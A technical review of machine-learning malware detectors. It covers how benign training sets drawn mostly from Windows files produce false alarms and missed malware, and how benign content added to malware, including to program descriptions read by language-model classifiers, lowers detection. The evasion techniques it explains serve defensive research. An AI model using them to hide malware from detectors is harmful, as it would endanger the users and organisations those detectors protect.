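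Microsoft has tested Project Ire, a language-model agent it introduced in August 2025, on both easy and difficult files. The agent takes a program apart with analysis tools and decides whether it is malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests. One used Windows drivers, with benign examples from Windows Update and malicious ones from a public database of drivers that attackers have used. The other used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify and that were awaiting expert review.

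| Measure | Windows drivers | Unresolved files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged files that are malicious) | 98% | 89% |
| TPR | 83% | 26% |
| FNR | 17% | 74% |
| FPR | 2% | 4% |

Both error rates were higher on the unresolved files, so a stricter or more lenient setting can't explain the difference. The published rates imply that a little over half the files in each test were malicious, so a large change in the proportion of malware can't explain the lower precision either.

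The FPR doubled, but missed malware increased more. The two tests do not show that the benign files caused that increase, because Ire judges each file separately and Microsoft does not describe any change of threshold between the tests. The malware was also different, and the driver test covered only one type of program. The unresolved files were newer than the language models' training data, while Microsoft does not say this about the drivers. The comparison does show that a good result on files from Windows Update is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on files that other systems leave unresolved.

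Microsoft's later publications contain no new error rates. Its *Project Ire* page repeats only the driver results and says that the system will become part of Defender. *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a single success from 2026, a backdoor that only one of 72 products on VirusTotal flagged on 28 May and seven of 70 flagged a week later. The rule that Kaya and colleagues used would have counted the file as benign in May and as malware in June.

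## Robustness when malware contains benign content

An unrepresentative benign set can also cause missed malware without causing false alarms. If a detector has learned to treat a feature as a sign of harmlessness, malware with that feature gets a lower score and may fall below the threshold, even if nobody has raised it. The scores of benign files don't change, so the false-positive rate would not alert the people who run the detector.

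The n-gram detector that relied on signs of Microsoft may well have this fault. Suppose the weights for a malicious file add up to 2, which the detector classifies as malware. If the file also contains a copyright notice whose fragments have a total weight of −3, the sum falls to −1 and the detector classifies the file as benign. A malware author might copy such a notice to make the file look trustworthy. Malicious code can also be inserted into a legitimate program, as in the 3CX attack, and the resulting file then shares most of that program's features.

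Kargarnovin and colleagues made the same argument but did not test it on a detector trained only on Windows files.

If benign content lowers the scores of malware by b, the false-negative rate becomes:

P(score − b < t | malware) = P(score < t + b | malware)

Lowering the scores by b therefore has the same effect on missed malware as raising the threshold by b. In the earlier example, a drop of 1.5 points would raise the FNR from 18% to 72%. If only one malicious file in ten has the benign content, the overall FNR is about 24%. The two effects also add up. If the vendor has already raised the threshold by 1.5 points to stop false alarms, the same drop makes the detector miss 98% of the malware with benign content.

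### Losses at a fixed threshold

Recent measurements confirm that benign content can greatly reduce detection, though the benign set in these tests did not consist of Windows files. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) tested language models that answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing a reply. They converted each program into a text description of its imports, strings, capabilities and code, and trained classifiers on what the models produced from it. They then added imports and strings typical of benign files to the descriptions without changing the thresholds.

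The comparison covers the 111 malicious files that had results at every amount of added benign content. One classifier, which used a model's internal representation of the text, caught 98 of these files at first and 56 when the added content reached 25% of the description. Another used the model's answers to 32 questions about the program's behaviour, and its detections fell from 87 to 46. Only 4% of the answers changed, but small shifts in many probabilities pushed files below the detection threshold. A combination of both classifiers lost the fewest detections, falling from 101 to 70.

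The benign set in this study was fairly varied, with files from software packages, Unix-style tools, installers and a Windows 10 image. The researchers had also removed compilation dates, compiler names and other known shortcuts from the descriptions, but the losses still occurred. However, the test changed descriptions of programs rather than the programs themselves, so the percentages may not apply to real files.

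In another test, Basciano and colleagues removed the quoted strings and section names. The first classifier then caught 61% of the malware from SOREL-20M, up from 53%, and they concluded that strings mostly count as evidence of harmlessness. But the classifier's FPR also rose, from 1.2% to 2.6%, and its AUC fell slightly. Without the strings, it gave higher scores to both benign and malicious files and was no better at telling them apart.

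A warning meant to help a classifier detect malware made it miss more. Some files contain text claiming they are safe, so the researchers built a filter that adds a warning to the description when it finds such text. In the development data, the filter flagged 17% of benign files and 2% of malware. In a test on malware with such claims, the claims reduced the first classifier's detection rate from 88% to 72%, and adding the warning reduced it further to 33%. According to the researchers, the classifier treated the warning as a sign of harmlessness because it was more common in benign files.

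### Training without files that are already known

Rules and allowlists usually handle known files first, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) asked in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* whether developers should also leave those files out of the training set. They removed Windows files from a benign set and then tested the detectors on malware with added benign content.

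The full collection had 76,506 malicious and 41,952 benign files. Most came from a public dataset collected in January 2022. The researchers added 9,864 benign files from Chocolatey packages, 2,648 system files from fresh installations of Windows 8.1, 10 and 11, and some files from earlier studies. They kept a tenth of the collection for testing and used a second test set from April 2022, with 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign files.

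The experiment used decision trees and a support vector machine, which draws a smooth boundary between the classes, both trained on EMBER features. One version of each model learned from all the training files. The other learned only from files that neither an allowlist nor about 2,700 public detection rules recognised. The allowlist covered all 2,648 Windows files, and the rules removed 16,329 malicious files from the training set. In use, the same allowlist and rules checked files before the second version did, while the first version worked alone.

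At 1% FPR, the decision trees with rules did about as well as the trees trained on all the files when tested on files from the same period, and better on the files from April. The support vector machine with rules also matched or beat the one trained on all the files, but only at an FPR slightly above 1%. Leaving out the known files therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all.

However, the rules raised false alarms on 0.96% of the benign files in the first test set and 0.89% of those in the second. Adjusting the learned model's threshold can't reduce these alarms. In the first test set, the rules flagged about 40 of the 4,162 benign files, and a false positive rate of 1% allows only 41, so the model could add at most one more. Some of the flagged files were borderline programs that a few antivirus products also detect, and others were legitimate Python installers.

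### Windows content and Chocolatey content

The team then tested 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families, after adding content from either Windows 10 programs or Chocolatey packages. The two models trained on all files missed fewer malicious files with the Windows content than with the Chocolatey content. If the detectors had relied on a simple "Microsoft or not" shortcut, the Windows content should have caused more misses.

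Detectors trained on Windows files could still learn the shortcut despite this result. Windows system files made up only 6% of the benign files in this study, so learning it would have helped the models little. Chocolatey packages made up almost a quarter, and content from them may have resembled the benign files used in training. But the simplest explanation for the lower number of misses, and the one Ponte and colleagues give, is that Windows programs are smaller on average, so less was added to each malicious file. A fair comparison would have added equal amounts from both sources.

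The detectors with rules were generally more robust to either kind of content, but this does not show that removing Windows files from the training set helped, because a malicious file that matched a rule before the content was added usually still matched afterwards. Some of the added content also triggered a rule by itself. One harmless Chocolatey program contained text that a rule uses to detect malware, along with other features that exempt the program as a whole. The exemption no longer applied when a fragment of the program was placed inside another file, so detection rose again when the researchers added larger amounts of Chocolatey content.

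The filter also changed both classes, removing about a quarter of the malicious training files but only about 6% of the benign ones as known Windows files. Any change in the learned models could have come from either removal, and the researchers tested the filtered models only together with the rules.

A follow-up by the same lead author, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), makes it unlikely that the filtered training set caused the improvement. The researchers put the rules first in every system they compared, after discarding any rule that had raised a false alarm in training. Decision trees came next, followed by a neural network that analyses behaviour in an emulator. The trees were trained on either all 100,212 training files or the 79,319 that the rules and allowlist did not recognise.

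When every system included rules, filtering the training data no longer gave any advantage. The standard system, trained on everything, was the most robust in almost all tests. The least robust systems were those that also trained the behavioural network on filtered data, in one case on only 3,373 reports instead of 67,611. In the standard system, the rules alone stopped about 75% of the altered malware when its makers did not know the rules, but only about 25% when they did. Much of the robustness reported in 2025 probably also came from the rules.

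This study again filtered both classes together. It removed 20,893 files, of which 2,648 were from Windows and the rest were malware, so its results can't isolate the effect of removing the Windows files.

### What the type of model contributes

EXE-Bench (July 2026) shows how much results depend on the type of model. Ponte and colleagues trained all 30 detectors on the same EMBER files and gave each three scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The performance score is the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, on test files from the same collection. The temporal score is the average F1 on files dated 2019 to 2022. The robustness score reflects how much malware a detector still catches as changes to the files get larger. Many of these changes, but not all, add benign content.

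| Detector | Input | Performance | Temporal | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | Hand-designed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB of the file | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB of the file | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | First 500 KB of the file | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | File converted to an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The decision trees and MalConv have the same performance score, so an ordinary test would not have revealed their difference in robustness. Both used the same benign set, so it can't explain the difference. Because MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response, added content can displace the evidence of malware. The trees' features describe the file as a whole and seem harder to change by adding content.

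BBDnn reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so much of the added content may lie beyond that point. Its high score therefore does not show that it has learned better signs of malware.

Variants of BBDnn built to withstand changes to a file scored between 0.45 and 0.62, well below the original. These variants classify many altered copies or separate parts of a file and then take a majority vote. Ponte and colleagues suggest that, after the change, many of the parts contained benign code, and the votes on those parts outnumbered the rest.

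*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* measured which parts of a file affect the verdicts of MalConv and BBDnn, both trained on EMBER. The code section accounted for about half of the total influence. Unused space between sections carries no information about what a program does, yet for MalConv it accounted for 26% of the influence in benign files and 9% in malware. For BBDnn, the shares were 41% and 11%. The difference between benign files and malware may be specific to files that come with Windows, since all 210 benign test files came from a fresh Windows 11 installation. The figures measure how strong the influence was, not whether it made a file look more harmless.

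A model can also be designed so that no feature counts as evidence of harmlessness. Kargarnovin and colleagues restricted their network to weights of zero or more, so adding text or function calls to a program cannot lower its malware score. The network then caught all 2,000 altered versions of one malicious program, even though the added material came from Windows files, but its detection rate on ordinary malware fell from 97.2% to 95.1%. With the same restriction, MalConv missed more than 99% of the altered versions, because the way it converts bytes into numbers still allows added content to lower the score.

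### What the data contribute

An older experiment instead kept the model fixed and changed the training data. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, compared MalConv networks trained on 8,598 files, on EMBER and on 12.5 million files. They added content to 400 malicious files that a network had detected. The table shows the share of these files that the network missed when the most content was added.

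| Added content | 8,598 files | EMBER | 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Taken from benign files | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Optimised against the network | 1% | 33% | 71% |

Random content had no effect, so the extra length alone did not cause the misses. Benign content caused fewer misses as the training set grew, as one would expect if a network trained on a small benign set learns to associate particular fragments with benign files. But the malicious set grew too, and the share of benign files rose from 47% in the smallest set to 82% in the largest. Optimised content caused more misses as the training set grew, so more data did not make the network more robust in general. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, later found that dataset size seemed to matter little for robustness, while model design mattered more.

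No study seems to have changed only the benign set and then measured robustness to benign content in malware. The closest is *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection* (2025), which tested a model that learns only from benign files and flags files that look different from them. Increasing the training set from 3,798 to 15,000 benign files improved the model's AUC and balanced accuracy on the same test files. The experiment did not include malware with added benign content.

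It is well established that benign content can hide malware from a detector and that the detector's design strongly affects how often this happens. A benign set of Windows files plausibly makes the problem worse, but this is an inference from how such detectors assign their weights.

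## Tests that reveal an unrepresentative dataset

Developers can check a dataset for faults before any customer complains. They can test the detector on files that somebody else collected, or measure how well a rule that cannot recognise harmful code performs. They can also retrain the detector after changing only the benign files. Retraining takes the most work, but it is the only one of these tests that isolates the effect of the benign set.

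### Files from another collection

Vieira and colleagues trained detectors on EMBER and BODMAS together and then tested them on four datasets with the same type of features. They reduced the 2,381 features to between 128 and 384 and trained several kinds of decision-tree model. The table covers one of these, LightGBM with 384 features. The EMBER baseline also uses LightGBM, which is software for boosted decision trees.

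| Test files | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, own test split | 99.8% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM (threats from 2022) | 99.8% | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO (malware built with attack tools) | 97.7% | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M, test split | 94.9% | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS (deliberately obfuscated files) | 55.0% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the detector missed 2.5% of the malware in its own test split and 64.5% in SOREL-20M. An AUC of 94.9% barely indicates this.

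A single outside dataset can also be falsely reassuring. A developer who tested only on TRITIUM would have concluded that the detector worked almost as well on outside data. INFERNO is too small for the stricter setting, because an FPR of 0.1% allows only one false alarm among its 1,432 benign files. The 81.9% therefore depends on the scores of one or two benign programs.

These results show that a detector can do well on its own test split and badly on another collection, but the drop alone isn't enough to identify which difference between the collections caused it. The results also don't measure the effect of a benign set made of Windows files, because EMBER and BODMAS both contain a wide range of benign software.

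### Causes other than the benign files

Such drops often happen because the malware is newer than the training files, as in EXE-Bench's tests on later files. That can't explain the SOREL-20M result, because SOREL-20M ends in April 2019 and the training set includes BODMAS, which runs to September 2020. Most of the training files come from EMBER and are older than BODMAS, but the detector still performed well on TRITIUM, whose malware is newer than anything in the training set.

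A different mix of malware is harder to rule out as the cause of a drop in accuracy. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) took all their benign files from EMBER and changed only the malware families. They trained on ten families and tested on ten others, chosen so that a model trained on one group would have trouble with the other. The accuracy of boosted decision trees fell from 99.6% on an ordinary split to 72.8% on the hardest ones. Half of the test files were malicious, so if the trees raised few false alarms, they missed about 54% of the malware. Because the researchers looked for difficult combinations, this result is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Still, accuracy can fall this much without any change in the source of the benign files.

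Labels may also contribute to the fall from 97.5% to 35.5%, because SOREL-20M may contain more of the doubtful files that EMBER leaves out. Decision trees that Nguyen and colleagues trained on SOREL-20M itself caught about 81% of its malware at a target FPR of 1%. This suggests that perhaps 17 points of the fall come from harder files and the other 45 from training on a different collection. The division is rough because the two teams built their models differently.

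The detection rate also depends on the model. Extra Trees, another decision-tree method, caught 54.6% of the SOREL-20M malware at 1% FPR after training on the same files. Vieira and colleagues reported it because it did best on that dataset out of 24 pairs of models, so its lead over LightGBM may be partly luck. They also kept only the features that best separated the classes in the training data, which could favour spurious features that would fail on other collections.

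Adding ERMDS to the training files made LightGBM much worse on SOREL-20M, where it then caught 6.0% of the malware at 1% FPR. Its result on its own test split barely changed (96.9%). Training on more data from more sources therefore doesn't always make a detector transfer better. ERMDS contributed both benign and malicious files, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

The same ambiguity affects a test of the Adobe Malware Classifier, whose benign training files did come mostly from Windows. Anderson and Roth ran it on EMBER, and it performed poorly, as one would expect if it had learned to separate Windows files from other software. But its training data were also old by then, and Anderson and Roth left open whether age, bias or both caused the poor results.

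### Whether the threshold changed

Vieira and colleagues do not say whether they set a new threshold for each dataset. They probably did, because "TPR at 1% FPR" on SOREL-20M normally means the TPR at the threshold where the detector flags 1% of SOREL-20M's own benign files. A threshold carried over from the training collection would have produced a different FPR.

If the threshold was unchanged, the benign test files do not affect the detection rate, so the whole fall to 35.5% would have to come from malware with lower scores. If a new threshold was set, benign files with higher scores could also be responsible. The lower AUC confirms that the scores of the two classes overlap more than before, but it does not show which class's scores changed.

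Researchers could resolve this by also publishing both error rates at the old threshold. Let t₁ be the threshold from the original collection and t₂ the one that restores the same FPR on the outside benign files. If FNR is the miss rate on the original malware and FNR′ the rate on the outside malware, then:

FNR′(t₂) − FNR(t₁) = [FNR′(t₁) − FNR(t₁)] + [FNR′(t₂) − FNR′(t₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of different malware at the old threshold. The second is the extra malware missed because the threshold had to change.

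Suppose, on the scale of the earlier worked example, that outside malware scores half a point lower on average and outside benign files score one point higher. At the old threshold, the detector misses 18% of the original malware and 34% of the outside malware. After the threshold is reset, it misses 72% of the outside malware. The different malware accounts for 16 percentage points of the increase, and the higher threshold accounts for 38. A paper that reported only the 18% and the 72% would not show how much each change contributed.

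Published figures sometimes allow part of this calculation. Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning*, trained LightGBM on BODMAS malware and on benign programs from a Windows 10 machine with Chocolatey packages. They then tested it on outside data, 804 malicious files collected from MalwareBazaar in November 2024 and 804 portable freeware programs. Recall fell from 99.4% in the original test to 53.7%, while precision fell only from 99.9% to 98.4%. These rates imply about seven false alarms among the 804 freeware programs, or 0.9%, compared with about 0.1% in the original test.

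The paper mentions no change of threshold. If the threshold stayed the same, the additional misses came from the new malware, not the new benign test files. The detector also raised few false alarms, whereas the n-gram detector trained mostly on Windows files flagged 43% of its portable freeware. The two detectors use different features, but the comparison fits the idea that varied benign training files prevent many false alarms.

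A detector trained on varied benign files can still miss unfamiliar malware. A second detector in the same study used records of program behaviour and caught only 41.4% of the outside malware. The researchers suggest that benign programs behave in more varied ways than malware from a limited number of families, so a model may treat any new behaviour as benign. The n-gram detector, by contrast, treated unfamiliar input as malware by default.

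### A deliberately naive baseline

A baseline is a simple method that researchers run for comparison. One of the simplest is the One-Rule model, which classifies using a single test on one feature, such as whether a file is larger than 200,000 bytes. In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) built one such rule for every feature in 17 security datasets and averaged the outputs of the useful rules. Most of the datasets contain network traffic, and three contain malware. On two of the traffic datasets, no rule did better than guessing, while on one group of attacks the average reached an AUC of 97.9%. A naive baseline's score is informative because it depends heavily on the dataset.

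In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) compared simple and complex models on eleven malware datasets, including EMBER. The simple models were One-Rule and AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, and the complex ones were LightGBM and neural networks. Scores reached more than 99%, and the gap between simple and complex models was only 5.6 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to a few dominant features whose values vary little within the datasets.

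A gap of 5.6 points can still matter a great deal in use. If it refers to accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of benign and malicious files, and all the additional errors are false alarms, the simple model's FPR is 11.2 points higher, which would mean 11,200 more false alarms per 100,000 benign files. The result undermines claims that a complicated model has learned something deep, but it does not show that the simple model is good enough to use.

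*The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026) describes a classifier for Android apps that used only package names, the labels under which programmers group the parts of an app. These names should be irrelevant, because a programmer can change them without changing what the app does. The classifier recorded which of 1,000 selected names occurred in each app and gave each name a weight.

Its F1 score averaged about 5% below that of Drebin, the best of six established detectors, though in one period it beat all six. The researchers had already removed several known faults from their main dataset. The benign and malicious apps both came from Google Play, each app appeared only once, and the detectors were trained on two years of apps and tested on the following two.

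Tegegn and Rubin built a second dataset with malware from VirusShare and benign apps from another repository, much as many Windows studies do. Almost all the detectors scored higher on it. File size may be part of the reason, since the benign apps averaged 17.5 MB and the malware 7.3 MB. A classifier that used only file size had an average precision (the area under a curve of precision against recall) of 72.3%, compared with 51.6% when both classes came from Google Play and about 50% for guessing.

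The detectors also seemed to age better on the dataset with mixed sources. Their average detection rate fell by 2.2 points between the first and second test years, compared with 12.9 points on the Google Play data. A difference between two sources can persist for years while malware changes, so a detector that barely declines in a test may have learned to tell the sources apart.

### How to read the baseline's score

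A high score from a classifier that uses only an irrelevant property suggests a problem with the dataset. The classifier has no information about what the programs do, so it can succeed only if that property differs between the benign and malicious files. A more complex model that can detect the same property, or a related one, could then reach the same score without learning anything about what makes a program harmful.

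For Windows files, a suitable baseline would label a program benign if its version information names Microsoft, and malicious otherwise. Suppose 95% of the benign files and 5% of the malware in a dataset name Microsoft. The rule then has a balanced accuracy of 95% on that dataset. If only 10% of benign files in deployment name Microsoft, its balanced accuracy there is 52.5%, little better than guessing. The rule takes minutes to run, and a high score on the dataset would be a strong reason to distrust the benign set.

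A baseline can also score highly on a representative dataset, because some malware is easy to recognise and a simple property can be a valid sign of it. Malware authors reuse code, so a package name may identify a malicious component that appears in many apps. The names in the Android study remained useful in later years, so they were not just accidents of one training set. Whether developers should rely on them depends on how easily attackers can change them and whether their link to malware also holds in other collections. Testing the baseline on outside files helps to check that link.

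A dataset may be unrepresentative even if the baseline scores low. The baseline may lack the property that distinguishes the classes, or the shortcut may require several features at once. For instance, a One-Rule model on header values could miss a pattern of build settings typical of Microsoft, while decision trees could find it. A high score does not prove that a particular detector uses the shortcut. To establish that, researchers have to examine the detector's features or change the property and see whether the verdict changes.

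### Swapping only the benign files

To find out what the benign set contributes, researchers can train the same model twice with the same malware. One version gets benign files from Windows, the other an equal number from varied software. Both versions then classify the same test malware and two sets of benign test files. This gives four combinations:

| Benign training files | Tested on Windows files | Tested on varied software |
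|---|---|---|
| Windows files | The result many papers publish | What users of such a detector would experience |
| Varied software | Whether the detector still accepts Windows files | What a better benign set can achieve |

The cell for training on varied data and testing on Windows data is worth including because a detector can also fail in that direction, as the instruction models of Zak and colleagues did.

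The varied test files should come from a different source than the varied training files. Otherwise both could share a spurious feature, such as the same installer, and the second detector would look better than it is. Windows and third-party programs also differ in size, age and packing. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences, which is what matters to someone choosing a benign set. Finding out which property is responsible would require repeating the experiment with files matched on one property at a time.

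For each detector, the researchers would choose a threshold on held-back benign files from its own training source and report:

- the FPR on each benign test set at that threshold
- the FNR at that threshold, which is the same for both benign test sets because the malware is the same
- the FNR after choosing a new threshold that gives a fixed FPR, such as 0.1%, on each type of benign file
- how much the results vary when they repeat the training with different samples.

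Let FNR(W, V) be the miss rate of the detector trained on Windows files when its threshold allows 0.1% false alarms on varied software. The first letter stands for the training files and the second for the files used to set the threshold. FNR(W, V) − FNR(W, W) is how much the miss rate rises when the Windows-trained detector's threshold is changed to make it usable on other software. FNR(W, V) − FNR(V, V) is how much the miss rate would fall if the detector were trained on varied software instead.

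The possible explanations predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Windows-trained detector on varied software, original threshold | After the threshold is reset for varied software |
|---|---|---|
| The benign training set does not matter | FPR about the same as for the other detector | FNR(W, V) ≈ FNR(V, V) |
| Windows files cause only false alarms | FPR far too high | FNR(W, V) ≈ FNR(W, W) |
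| False alarms turn into missed malware | FPR far too high | FNR(W, V) well above FNR(W, W) and FNR(V, V) |
| Varied software is harder for any detector | FPR too high | FNR(W, V) ≈ FNR(V, V), both above FNR(W, W) |

More than one hypothesis can be partly true. For instance, varied software could be harder for any detector, and training on Windows files could make the loss worse.

To test detection of malware that imitates Microsoft, the researchers would also add the same Microsoft version information to copies of the test malware, leaving both detectors' thresholds unchanged. If the Windows-trained detector misses many more of the altered copies than of the originals, and the other detector does not, the benign set has caused the Windows-trained detector to miss malware without any false alarms.

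Because both detectors are tested on the same malicious files, even fairly small differences are measurable. Suppose that, out of 1,000 malicious files, 60 are caught only by the detector trained on varied software and 20 only by the one trained on Windows files. The difference in FNR is four percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of test malware. The supply of benign files limits the test more, because by the standard that Nguyen and colleagues use, measuring an FPR of 0.1% would require 100,000 benign files of each type.

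### Partial versions of the swap

No published study seems to have run the complete experiment on Windows programs. Mohammed and Zhang's packing experiment, which changed only the benign files, comes closest to the training half. When all benign files were unpacked, the most important feature in four of five runs was the text "QQSV". These letters are the byte values of four common machine instructions, which the researchers trace to Microsoft's compiler. The text occurred in 3,018 benign files and in fewer than 400 malicious ones, where packing usually hides it.

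Once the benign set included packed programs, fragments of digital certificates became the leading features instead, and they remained so even when every file in the dataset was packed. Boosted decision trees showed much the same pattern as the neural network. What a model learns therefore depends on the makeup of the benign set, even if the malware stays the same. But the researchers published no false positive or false negative rates, and did not test a model trained on one mix of benign files on the benign files from another mix.

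Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, tested models across sources of Android apps. They trained detectors with one class, benign apps or malware, from Google Play and the other from a group of third-party markets. Drebin reached an F1 score of 0.90 when each class in the test set came from the same source as in training. When they swapped the sources in the test set, its score fell to 0.08, and four other detectors did no better. With both classes from Google Play in training and testing, Drebin scored 0.78. The detectors had evidently learned to recognise the market. Because the swap changed both the benign apps and the malware, the result doesn't show how much either class contributed, and an F1 score doesn't separate false alarms from misses.

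The filtering experiment in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection* does not isolate the effect of the benign set either, because the filter removed malware as well as benign files. The researchers in the 2016 n-gram study had all the files needed to fill the four cells but did not combine them this way.

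## Building a better benign set and reporting its limits

A better benign set starts with a description of the files the detector will have to judge. In *Malware Bytes*, Holt and Raff (2024) describe how skipping this step led users to abandon a detector from their own team at the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, a US government research centre. The team followed the usual method in the literature, taking benign files from a clean Windows installation, and got excellent results in the laboratory. The partners who then tried the detector in the field replied that it labelled everything as malware and that they did not want to keep using it. Holt and Raff give no error rates.

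### Defining the target

The description should name the deployment (such as office computers or a software company's build servers), the stage at which the detector runs, and the consequences of each kind of error. Holt and Raff mention forensic investigations, where staff already assume malware is present and will accept many false alarms to find it. Other users want every file ranked by risk, so the AUC is more useful to them than the error rates at any one threshold.

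Developers also have to decide whether to count each distinct file once or once for each computer it is found on. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 distinct benign files. A thousand are common programs, each found on 500 computers, and the other 9,000 are each found on one. The second method gives a count of 509,000.

| Benign files flagged | FPR, distinct files | FPR, weighted by encounters |
|---|---|---|
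| 90 rare files | 0.90% | 0.018% |
| 90 rare files and one common program | 0.91% | 0.116% |

One more mistake barely changes the rate that counts each file once, but it makes the rate weighted by number of computers more than six times as high. Analysts who investigate each new file once need the unweighted rate. The weighted rate is closer to what users experience if the product interrupts them on every computer. Most public datasets contain each file once and don't record how many computers it was on, so they can only give the unweighted rate.

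### Sampling by publisher and software type

*Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data* (Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from survey research that help locate a gap in a benign set. Coverage error occurs when the source lacks part of the target population, as VirusTotal lacks most in-house programs. Sampling error occurs when researchers choose unrepresentative files from the source, such as only the Windows files from an ordinary computer. Non-response error occurs when they drop some of the chosen files, such as those that a few antivirus products flag.

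To reduce sampling error with quotas, developers list the types of software in the deployment, collect a set number of files of each type, and limit how many may come from one publisher. Without that limit, a few large companies can supply most of the set. The Chocolatey collection of Dambra and colleagues averages at most about a dozen files per signer, but a few signers may still have contributed far more.

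Quotas do not reduce coverage error because they cannot add files that the source lacks. Publisher is also a crude category. Microsoft signs both ordinary Windows files and the Defender updates that were so hard for the endpoint detector to classify, and many benign programs have no signature. Developers therefore need to sample by software type within large publishers and treat unsigned files as a separate group.

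### Collecting files from endpoints

Files from the deployment itself best represent what the detector will scan, especially if developers collect them at the stage where it will run. The main obstacle is privacy, because a harmless file can contain customer data, passwords or details of a company's network. In a webinar hosted by Black Hat (2018), researchers set out to prove that organisations were leaking data through files on online services and that simple tools could find it. They had to redact parts of the presentation after people from several companies asked that nothing in it be traceable to them.

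Copyright is another obstacle. Endgame's *Introducing Ember* cites copyright as the reason the company published EMBER without the files. A vendor can likewise calculate features on each endpoint and collect only the resulting numbers. But networks that read raw bytes cannot use these numbers, and analysts can't go back to the file to check a doubtful label.

To set a threshold, the vendor needs even less data, only the scores. In the earlier example of 100,000 benign and 10 malicious files a day, a vendor could choose the threshold that flags the highest-scoring 0.1% of all files, or about 100 a day. At most 10 of these are malware, so the FPR is between 0.09% and 0.1%, and the vendor can establish this without anyone labeling or uploading a file. This method keeps false alarms within the limit but does not improve the detector, and the customers who agree to share scores may not be typical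 of the rest.

### Reweighting files already collected

If new files are hard to get, developers can change how much each existing file counts in training. For a benign file with properties x, the weight is:

w(x) = p_deployed(x) / p_training(x)

Here p_deployed(x) is the share of deployed benign files with these properties, and p_training(x) is their share of the benign training set. Multiplying each file's error by its weight turns the average over the training set into the average over deployed files:

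Σ p_training(x) × w(x) × error(x) = Σ p_deployed(x) × error(x)

This holds only if every kind of file the detector scans in deployment also occurs in the training set. The table shows an invented set of 10,000 benign files.

| Kind of file | Training files | Training share | Deployed share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows files | 8,000 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Third-party applications | 1,990 | 19.9% | 50% | 2.5 |
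| Developer tools | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| In-house programs | 0 | 0% | 10% | undefined |

Weighting cannot correct the last row because the training set contains no in-house programs. The formula would divide by zero, and a weight would have no error to multiply. The detector could call every in-house program malware without increasing its training error.

The developer tools show a milder form of the problem. Ten files have to represent a tenth of the deployment, so any peculiarity they share counts a hundredfold. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of how much information remains after weighting. It is about 710 for this set, so the 10,000 weighted files carry roughly as much information as 710 equally weighted files.

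Developers rarely know the shares, so they have to estimate them. One way starts from a test that Thirumuruganathan and colleagues use to detect sampling bias. They take equal numbers of training and deployed files, train a simple classifier on half of them to tell the two groups apart, and test it on the other half. An accuracy near 50% means the groups look alike, and the researchers treat 60% or more as a sign of bias. A file's estimated weight is d / (1 − d), where d is the classifier's probability that the file came from the deployment. A file with d = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with d = 0.99 gets 99.

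The weights are therefore most extreme where the two groups differ most, which is also where they are based on the fewest training files. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues rejected reweighting for their own purposes because its effectiveness drops steeply as the two groups diverge. A benign set made only of Windows files is close to the worst case for this method.

### Training and testing across sources

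Developers who have benign files from several sources can train on all but one source, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source in turn. Unlike a random split, this shows how the detector handles software that somebody else collected. Download sites and package managers often carry the same programs, and this overlap inflates the results, so developers should first remove files and installers that appear in more than one source. The test also cannot reveal a gap that all the sources share. For example, if no source contains in-house software, the detector can do well in every round and still misclassify it.

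Source information can also be useful during training. Towards Data Science's *Covariate Shift in Malware Classification* warns that the usual penalties for complicated models may not help when deployed files differ from the training files. The L1 penalty in the n-gram experiment was one of these, and it left fragments of Microsoft's name in the model because a simple shortcut is cheap. Seymour's dissertation, which also describes the labelling of more than 33 million malware samples, addresses this with its penalty on features that work in only one data source. A simple version of this idea would minimise:

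Σ error + λ × Σ cⱼ × |wⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the model's weight for feature j, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and cⱼ is larger for features whose association with malware varies between sources. A fragment of "Microsoft Corporation" would get a high cⱼ if it appeared in nearly all benign files in one collection but few in another.

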